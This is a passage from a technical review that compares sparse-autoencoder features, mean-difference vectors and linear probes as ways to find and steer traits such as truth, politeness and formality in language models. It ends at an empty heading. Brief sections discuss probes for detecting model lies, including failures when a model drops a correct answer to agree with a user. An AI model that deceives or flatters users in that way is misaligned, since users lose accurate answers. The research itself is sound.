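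In Pythia-160M, a small open model, two SAEs with 32,768 units shared 42 per cent of their features, although they were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in random seed. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on the output of a feedforward block, shared only 30 per cent. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

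Many of these orphans have a clear meaning. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the unit was active. The unit paired with it in the other dictionary, at a cosine of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. So a politeness researcher could find a convincing unit for apologies in one SAE and nothing like it in a second.

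Even at the same level of sparsity, overlap was higher for SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty on the units' total activity than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active units and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies reported that more than 90 per cent of features matched across seeds in GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, which is evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE would converge on the features the model uses.

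Paulo and Belrose also learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Features that match across two Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore match partly because of the shared seed. Two studies that report the same Gemma Scope feature have not detected it independently, because both took it from the same SAE.

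### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 units. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covers that information, which is now counted twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction. For example, an SAE with 1,536 units had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the SAE with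 768 units had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3.

Some of the other features in the larger dictionaries come from feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the larger dictionary, though the model is the same in both cases. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, the "blue square" feature has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ with each.

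Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the columns, so the breakdown is far from exact. The study covers just two language models and no very large SAEs.

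### What splitting does to a cosine

Splitting alone is enough to produce wide angles between methods. Suppose an SAE has four perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ to $f_4$, for "please", thanks, apologies and hedging, and that the mean difference for politeness is their equal sum, $v = f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4$. The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and its dot product with each feature is 1, so

$$\cos(v, f_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.5$$

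If the politeness vector $v$ is the sum of four orthogonal features of equal length, each feature has a cosine of 0.5 with $v$, an angle of 60 degrees. With 25 such features the cosine is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, an angle of 78 degrees. In both cases the features together reproduce $v$ exactly. A researcher who picks the best single feature would therefore report a cosine of 0.5 or 0.2, while one who finds the whole group would report perfect agreement.

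A better measure is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace the features span. For perpendicular features, this is the sum of the squared cosines, which is 1 here ($4 \times 0.25$ or $25 \times 0.04$). The number of features has to stay small, because any $d$ linearly independent features span all $d$ dimensions and can rebuild any vector, including a random one. A fairer test would be how much better a few politeness features rebuild the politeness vector than the vector for an unrelated trait.

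The same thing can happen between two SAEs. Let the second dictionary contain

$$g_1 = \tfrac12(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4), \quad g_2 = \tfrac12(f_1+f_2-f_3-f_4),$$
$$g_3 = \tfrac12(f_1-f_2+f_3-f_4), \quad g_4 = \tfrac12(f_1-f_2-f_3+f_4)$$

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and every cosine between an $f$ and a $g$ is 0.5 or -0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features, yet they span the same subspace. (Training would favour whichever set gives the sparser code, but that preference could be weak.)

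### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the seed dependence in real SAEs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, changing only the seed. For each feature $e_i$ in one SAE, they calculated how often it reappeared in the other 95:

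$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if SAE number $k$ contains any feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to $e_i$, and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75. Paulo and Belrose's shares are much lower, but they required the encoders to match too and used larger dictionaries and other models. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth unstable. (The paper gives 52 and 10 per cent in one table and 45 and 8 per cent in another, for what looks like the same setting.)

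Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off random sets of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than switching off sets of unstable features four times as large. They made the unstable sets larger because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features often respond to word beginnings or punctuation, and the word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. "Phrase" appears in 32 per cent of the descriptions of stable features and 4 per cent of those of unstable ones. A feature for apologies would look more like the stable group, which is mildly encouraging for research on traits.

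The type of SAE made a large difference here too. JumpReLU, in the table below, is an SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each unit.

| SAE type (GPT-2, layer 7) | Average active units | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In these three rows, the SAEs that reconstruct activations better have less repeatable features. The trade-off isn't strict. At a higher setting, JumpReLU and TopK both explained 0.902 of the variance, but 3.8 per cent of JumpReLU's features were unstable, compared with 11.8 per cent of TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many seeds, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary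 one and explained about as much variance.

The evidence for subspaces comes from the decoder columns. Individual unstable features hardly ever recur across SAEs, but the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features account for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as for its own. However, this subspace is large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable features. A shared subspace of that size gives little support to a claim about any particular trait.

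A synthetic model shows the mechanism more clearly because its true features are known. Gerasimov and colleagues made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these activations from different seeds all recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. The learned counterparts of the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. A shared subspace can therefore produce unstable features, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show all unstable features in real SAEs arise this way.

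As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the SAEs' features could still score highly, but very few of the features were stable across seeds. Repeating the training with different seeds can therefore expose meaningless features even when their descriptions seem plausible.

### SAE features against mean differences and probes

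Xie measured the cosine between SAE features and mean differences for a range of behaviours. None of these behaviours is a trait, but the results show what to expect when a single SAE feature is used to represent a whole behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 |
| Answering in lower case | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 |
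| Answering in capitals | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.49 |
| Answering in JSON, a data format | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.45 |
| Answering in one of eight languages | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Keeping to a set length | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.10 |

All of these figures are far above chance except the one for length, which is close to it. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with any given vector. On the length task, neither kind of vector improved much on putting the instruction in the prompt, so it's doubtful that either captured length.

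The values near 0.5 are less impressive beside another of Xie's comparisons. The mean differences for capitals and for lower case have a cosine above 0.5 with each other, so each is at least as close to the vector for the opposite behaviour as to the SAE feature for its own. Both therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. This is probably because both instructions also asked for an answer in English, while the unsteered prompts asked for neither English nor a particular letter case, so both mean differences include whatever such requests add.

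Similar cosines also went with very different steering results. The two methods steered about equally well for lower case. For JSON, the mean difference produced correct output in 98 per cent of cases and the best of three SAE features in 44 per cent, but for capitals the SAE feature did better, at 82 per cent against 66. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference for reasoning made answers to mathematical word problems begin with "First", and the SAE feature acted much like adding the word "to" to the prompt. The mean difference scored higher on one set of problems (59 against 52 per cent) and lower on another (56 against 71), where it did worse than no steering. These are single runs, but the two vectors seem to encourage different ways of starting an answer, so feature splitting probably doesn't fully explain the wide angle between them.

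Comparisons with probes show a similar spread. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* ranked SAE features by how strongly they responded to a behaviour and found that their cosines with a probe direction fell roughly exponentially down the ranking, apart from the low-ranked close matches mentioned earlier. The paper's search for neighbouring features also shows that split features are hard to recognise by cosine. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for strong frustration or anger had a cosine of only 0.20 with one for profanity and strong negative emotions, whereas a feature for medical test results had a cosine of 0.44 with one for punctuation marks that signal a pause.

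### Steering with one feature or with hundreds

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. Mean differences were among the best methods for detection, and prompting was the best for steering. Sparse autoencoder features weren't competitive at either task.

AxBench used individual SAE features, where splitting should harm results most. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering* combined between 100 and 1,500 features into one vector and got better results. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's success rate on three tasks: using a fact in the prompt that contradicts its training, writing positively, and avoiding toxic language.

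| Steering vector | Contradicting fact | Positive writing | Non-toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE features, four ways of choosing them | 58.5 to 59.8 | 44.4 to 50.0 | 71.3 to 73.8 |

The combined features roughly match the mean difference on the first task and slightly beat it on the others. The paper chose the number of features by steering performance, though, and the mean difference has no such setting to tune. Adding more features didn't always help. Some sets made of the top 50 features plus 50 picked at random from ranks 50 to 150 did better than the top 100.

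Combining features also makes the SAE less independent of the mean difference. The decoder is linear, so averaging its output over the positive and the negative texts and subtracting gives

$$\bar{\hat{h}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{h}}^{-} = W_d\,(\bar{z}^{+} - \bar{z}^{-})$$

The left-hand side is the mean difference of the reconstructions, which equals the ordinary mean difference apart from whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. The right-hand side is the sum of all the features, each weighted by the difference in its average activity. If a researcher uses every feature with these weights, the two methods must agree, whether or not the model has the trait. The combined vectors in the table use only some of the features and slightly different weights, so they need not agree as closely, but they are still closely related to the mean difference. A single feature is a more independent check, but it is also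 the case in which splitting is most likely to produce a wide angle.

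## Truth: mean differences and trained probes compared

A mean difference and a linear probe are easier to compare with each other than with an SAE feature, because a researcher can calculate both from the same labelled activations. Researchers have compared them most often on truth, partly because truth labels are easy to produce and rarely disputed. A program can put city names into a template and produce thousands of statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, whereas somebody has to judge whether each sentence is polite. Researchers also have a practical motive, since a reliable reading of what a model represents as true could expose false answers that users can't check for themselves.

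Truth is a property of statements rather than a trait, and an honest speaker can say something false by mistake. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows a definition on which a false answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies plain factual statements and explicitly leaves out deception. A test for dishonesty would have to show both that the model's activations mark a statement as false and that the model asserts it anyway. A truth direction could therefore supply only the first part.

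### Why the two directions differ

Let $\delta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$ be the mean difference between true and false statements. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each class, which describes how the true statements vary among themselves, and assume that the false ones vary in the same way. A direction $w$ separates the classes well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread of scores within a class:

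$$D(w) = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

To find the best $w$, rescale the axes so that the spread is the same in every direction. With $u = \Sigma^{1/2} w$, the formula becomes

$$D = \frac{u^\top (\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

This is the length of the projection of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ onto $u$, so it is largest when $u$ points along that vector. Converting back to the original axes gives $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If the activations in both classes are normally distributed, no other classifier separates them better, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction given unlimited data. This direction matches the mean difference when the spread is equal in all directions, which it isn't in a language model.

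Take an example with one noisy axis and one quiet axis. On average, true statements lie 1 higher than false ones on the noisy axis and 0.1 higher on the quiet axis. The standard deviation within each class is also 1 on the noisy axis and 0.1 on the quiet one, so the variances are 1 and 0.01. The best probe divides each part of the mean difference by its variance:

$$\delta = (1,\ 0.1), \qquad \Sigma = \text{diag}(1,\ 0.01), \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = (1,\ 10)$$

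$$\cos(\delta, \Sigma^{-1}\delta) = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{2}{10.1} = 0.20$$

| Direction | Gap between average scores | Spread within a class | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Probe (1, 10) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 0.84 |

The two directions are 79 degrees apart, but neither is a mistake. The mean difference measures how the average true statement differs from the average false one, and most of that difference lies on the noisy axis. The probe weights the axes to tell the classes apart. Both axes are equally informative because the gap between the classes is one standard deviation on each, so the probe gives the quiet axis ten times the weight of the noisy one to make them count equally.

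A second example shows how a probe can use an unrelated axis to cancel noise. Suppose $\delta = (1, 0)$, both variances are 1, and the two axes have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The best probe then lies along $(1, -0.9)$. If the second axis measured how famous the city is, subtracting it would remove the variation that comes from fame and raise the separation from 1 to 2.3. Steering with this vector would push the model towards "true" but also, unintentionally, towards "obscure city".

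Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a result from brain imaging to convert one direction into the other. The weights that best extract a signal differ from the pattern that the signal leaves in the data, but multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. Here the pattern is the mean difference. In the example, $\Sigma$ times $(1, 10)$ is $(1, 0.1)$ again. (With the covariance of all the statements together, the result is 1.5 times as long but points the same way.)

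For any direction $v$, the separation equals the best probe's separation times the covariance-weighted cosine between $v$ and that probe. In the example, the weighted cosine is 0.71 and the best probe's separation is 1.41, which gives a separation of $0.71 \times 1.41 = 1.0$. This largely explains why the weighted cosine predicted so well how a truthfulness probe from one domain would do in another. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found a close linear relationship between the weighted cosine and the AUROC in all eight combinations of model, layer and concept that it tested, and a much weaker one for the plain cosine.

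### Accuracy and causal effect

Marks and Tegmark compared the methods in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements gave the locations of cities, translated Spanish words or compared numbers. Most kinds also had an opposite version, made by adding "not" or swapping "larger" for "smaller". They trained each probe on one kind of statement and tested it on the others. They called the mean difference a "mass-mean probe" and applied the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction only when the training and test statements were of the same kind, because a new kind has a different covariance.

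Besides logistic regression, Marks and Tegmark tested contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced shortly before. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements lie far apart, without labels showing which is true. Because it uses no labels, it can't reproduce labeling errors, which makes it attractive as an independent check. But the statements in a pair rarely differ only in truth. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already shown that some earlier truth classifiers failed on statements containing "not", and Marks and Tegmark note that contrast-consistent search has similar trouble. A direction that fails in this way probably tracks something that only correlates with truth in the training data.

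The mean difference was less accurate than the other two methods in the smallest model and about as accurate in the larger ones. In the larger models, every method trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly.

Their effects agreed much less. Marks and Tegmark showed each model a translation and asked whether it was true or false. As the model processed the end of the statement, they added a vector to make it treat a false statement as true, or subtracted the vector to make it treat a true statement as false. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

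| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
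| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across all the training sets of true and false statements, including two sets that compare numbers. The gap was very wide in the 13B model and small in the 70B model.

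Marks and Tegmark's scaling of the vectors explains some of this gap. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same output on its own probe as the average true statement. For the mean difference, the result is $\delta$ itself. For a trained probe, the vector has length $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos(w,\delta)$, so a wide angle between $w$ and $\delta$ makes the intervention weak. In the example above, the probe's vector would be $(0.02, 0.20)$, a fifth as long as $\delta$. It moves the noisy axis by 0.02, where true and false statements differ by 1. If the rest of the model responds mainly to the noisy axis, adding this vector will have almost no effect.

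A large effect on the 13B model's verdicts doesn't establish that a vector represents truth. The vectors in the last two rows of the table come from text with no factual claims, which ended in either a very probable or an improbable word. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability go in opposite directions, but the mean difference still moved the model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so a push towards "probable" could easily look like a push towards "true".

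### Comparing the directions at equal cost

Sadeghi and Becker removed the problem of unequal pushes. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the direction $(1, 1)$, which lies between $(1, 10)$ and $(1, 0.1)$. A heavy penalty on a logistic-regression probe has a similar effect, which may partly explain why the two methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* explains that the two agreed less closely on honesty in Qwen because the honest and dishonest activations overlap more in that model, so the classifier's boundary has to rotate further from the mean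 difference to separate them.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. They set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Their truth data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers often repeat popular misconceptions, and they ran the same tests on sentiment. The directions near the probe end were the best classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

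Steering for truth gave the opposite order. The best classifier moved the model's preference for true answers over false ones 21 to 64 per cent as far as the mean difference did. No direction in the range beat the mean difference by the 10 per cent that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance, so the mean difference keeps its advantage when the pushes are comparable. A simple model correctly predicted where in the range steering would work best by assuming that only the part of a push along $\delta$ changes behaviour. However, these probes were computed from the formula rather than trained with an optimiser, and pushes that are equally disruptive on unrelated sentences may not be equally disruptive on the questions.

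*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an extreme version of the same split for hallucination, a model's confident production of falsehoods. One direction separated the fake cases from the real ones perfectly, while the direction that steered the behaviour reached an AUC of only about 0.7 as a classifier. The paper argues that no single detection direction exists, because a subspace of directions detects equally well. It also warns against using the angle between a detector and the steering direction to predict whether steering will work. The cosine between them was near chance for both hallucination and answer format.

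### Truth and negation

In these cases, researchers calculated different directions from the same statements. A single method can also give different directions when the statements change, most clearly when they are negated. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that truth takes up two dimensions. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence. The other, $t_P$, depends on polarity, so it points the opposite way when the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature like $t_P$ might represent close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

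A mean difference from affirmative statements is then $t_G + t_P$, and one from negated statements is $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two mean differences is

$$\frac{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2}{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 + \lVert t_P \rVert^2}$$

The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is negative when the association signal ($t_P$) is stronger, zero when the two signals are equally strong, and close to 1 when the general truth signal ($t_G$) dominates. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both signals layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 $t_G$ was ahead. Treating these shares as squared lengths gives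 a rough cosine of -0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B, where city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally along the same line. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage rather than truth directions in general.

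Agreement between methods would mislead most in the early layers. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on new affirmative ones from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A mean difference computed from the same affirmative statements would contain the same $t_P$, so the two methods could agree for the wrong reason, as they could with sentence length in the politeness example.

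Bao and colleagues asked whether this failure comes from the probe or from the language model. They trained four kinds of classifier on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, using six topics and eight models. The classifiers were logistic regression, a mean-difference probe, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between classes) and a small neural network. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in both versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the four classifiers hardly differed.

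That suggests the models are the main cause. But success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar, and the eight models differ in many ways besides capability. Bao and colleagues also trained the probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared to 1.0 for the trained weights, so the probes had found something the model learned rather than creating the separation themselves.

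In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the topics.

### Harder statements, instructions and context

Statements about cities and translations only require a model to recall facts. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, and sums with up to three operations. Probes for simple facts reached almost perfect accuracy in the early to middle layers, and their directions converged in the later ones. For counting and arithmetic, the separation appeared later and the directions converged less. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Accuracy fell as soon as the list had three cities, when a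 model can no longer just check two facts. The pattern held in all four models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

These results may show less than they seem to. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, and a model that fails to work out a sum has no correct verdict on it to represent. The statements in their data also get longer as they get harder.

Adding an instruction changes the probe's direction even for simple facts. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:", the probe was almost at right angles to the probe for the same statements without an instruction. Probes for differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Removing "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the one without an instruction. Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less. Much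 of the rotation may therefore occur because the model is about to reply.

Background text has a similar influence. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters write replies that supported or rejected a claim, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They subtracted the activation just before a false reply from the activation just before a true one, and measured how far the passage rotated the resulting vector. The rotation was close to 90 degrees in early layers and never reached zero. In the Llama and Mistral models it started to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller models it was smallest at layers 20 to 25.

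Passages that contradicted what a model had learned rotated the vector most. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they rotated it 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge did not consistently rotate it further than irrelevant text did. Each vector comes from a single pair of activations, so part of every angle is probably noise, but the comparison with irrelevant text shows that the contradiction itself adds to the rotation.

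### From true statements to honest speakers

To measure honesty, a truth direction has to work when the model has a reason to say something false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others and on some earlier tests of deception. But they were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, in which case a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the expectation that the model would say something false.

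A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them. A single general direction can therefore classify every case, even though no narrow training set produces it. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but steering with the general direction slightly reduced it. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a blend of narrow ones, with only the narrow ones affecting what the model writes. The steering test used only factual questions, though, which favours directions learned from facts.

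When a truth probe and a mean difference point in very different directions, a researcher can check whether the estimators are responsible by multiplying the probe by the covariance of the activations. If the result lies close to the mean difference, the formulas explain the angle, and it is no evidence against a common representation of truth. This check can't explain why mean differences from affirmative and negated statements are at right angles in a middle layer, since the same estimator produced both. In that case, truth could not be separated from association using the affirmative statements alone, so a better algorithm would not have helped. Marks and Tegmark got better results by adding negated city statements to the training data, after which their probes also did better on negated statements about translations from Spanish.

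## Formality, sentiment and refusal: different directions with similar effects

Negated statements helped to separate truth from association, but sometimes no amount of extra data can show which direction is the right one. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when many values fit all possible observations equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that steering vectors are non-identifiable if the only evidence for them is what the model writes. If so, two methods could find vectors at right angles that both make a model more formal, and neither would be wrong.

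### Directions that later layers ignore

When a researcher steers at one layer, the remaining layers turn the altered activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a small push, the change in these scores is roughly proportional to the steering vector:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of scores and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each token's score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If a vector $n$ is in the null space of $J$, meaning $Jn = 0$, then $J(v+n) = Jv$, so adding $n$ to the steering vector $v$ does not change its first-order effect on the scores.

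Suppose activations have three coordinates and later layers use only the first two. Steering with $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,3)$ or $(1,0,-3)$ then has the same effect, although the cosine between the first two vectors is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ and the cosine between the last two is $-0.8$. More steering experiments on the same prompts would never distinguish them. New prompts would help only if later layers used the third coordinate on some of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the ignored directions are mostly the same for every prompt.

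The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a language model has a large null space. The Jacobian has many more rows than columns (about 50,000 tokens against a few thousand dimensions, by the paper's figures), so the zero vector may be the only one with no effect. The paper relies on an effective rank, which ignores directions whose influence is below a small fraction of the strongest direction's. Those directions still have a weak effect, so a large enough push along them would change the output.

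The argument also concerns only what a researcher can infer from outputs. Anyone can recompute a mean difference from the recorded activations, but the outputs alone don't show which part of it affects the model. A researcher who can calculate $J$ can find out by comparing $Jv_1$ with $Jv_2$ instead of $v_1$ with $v_2$. In the example, multiplying by $J$ removes the third coordinate, so the two vectors become identical.

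### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the middle layer of each model. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. In a formality pair, for example, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. From the activations on these prompts, they calculated a mean difference and the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. They used ready-made classifiers to score the steered outputs for each trait.

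The paper compares the two vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper treats the vectors as equivalent when $d$ is below 0.2.

| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: $d$ | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
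| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | -0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | -0.11 | -0.32 | -0.10 |
| Agreeableness | -0.33 | -0.07 | 0.24 | -0.02 |

The paper singles out sentiment in Llama, where the vectors are 123 degrees apart and $d$ is only 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Researchers often choose the sign that makes the positive examples score higher on average than the negative ones, which guarantees a positive cosine with the mean difference. The three negative cosines show that Venkatesh and Kurapath did not do this. Reversing the sentiment component would change its cosine from -0.54 to 0.54 and make this the closest pair in the table.

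The arbitrary sign also makes the matching scores harder to explain. If the mean difference makes Llama's writing more positive, a vector 123 degrees away should normally make it more negative. Either most of both vectors has no effect on later layers, or neither vector changed sentiment very much. The second explanation is plausible because the principal component is found without labels. It follows whatever varies most among the prompts, which could be their topic, so there is little reason to expect it to control sentiment.

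The published effect sizes don't show how far steering moved each trait from the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably moved behaviour in the intended direction, but every $d$ they report compares one steered output with another, and they show unsteered scores only in a chart. If steering with the mean difference moved a trait by just 0.15, an unsteered model would also count as equivalent to a steered one.

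### How much a small difference shows

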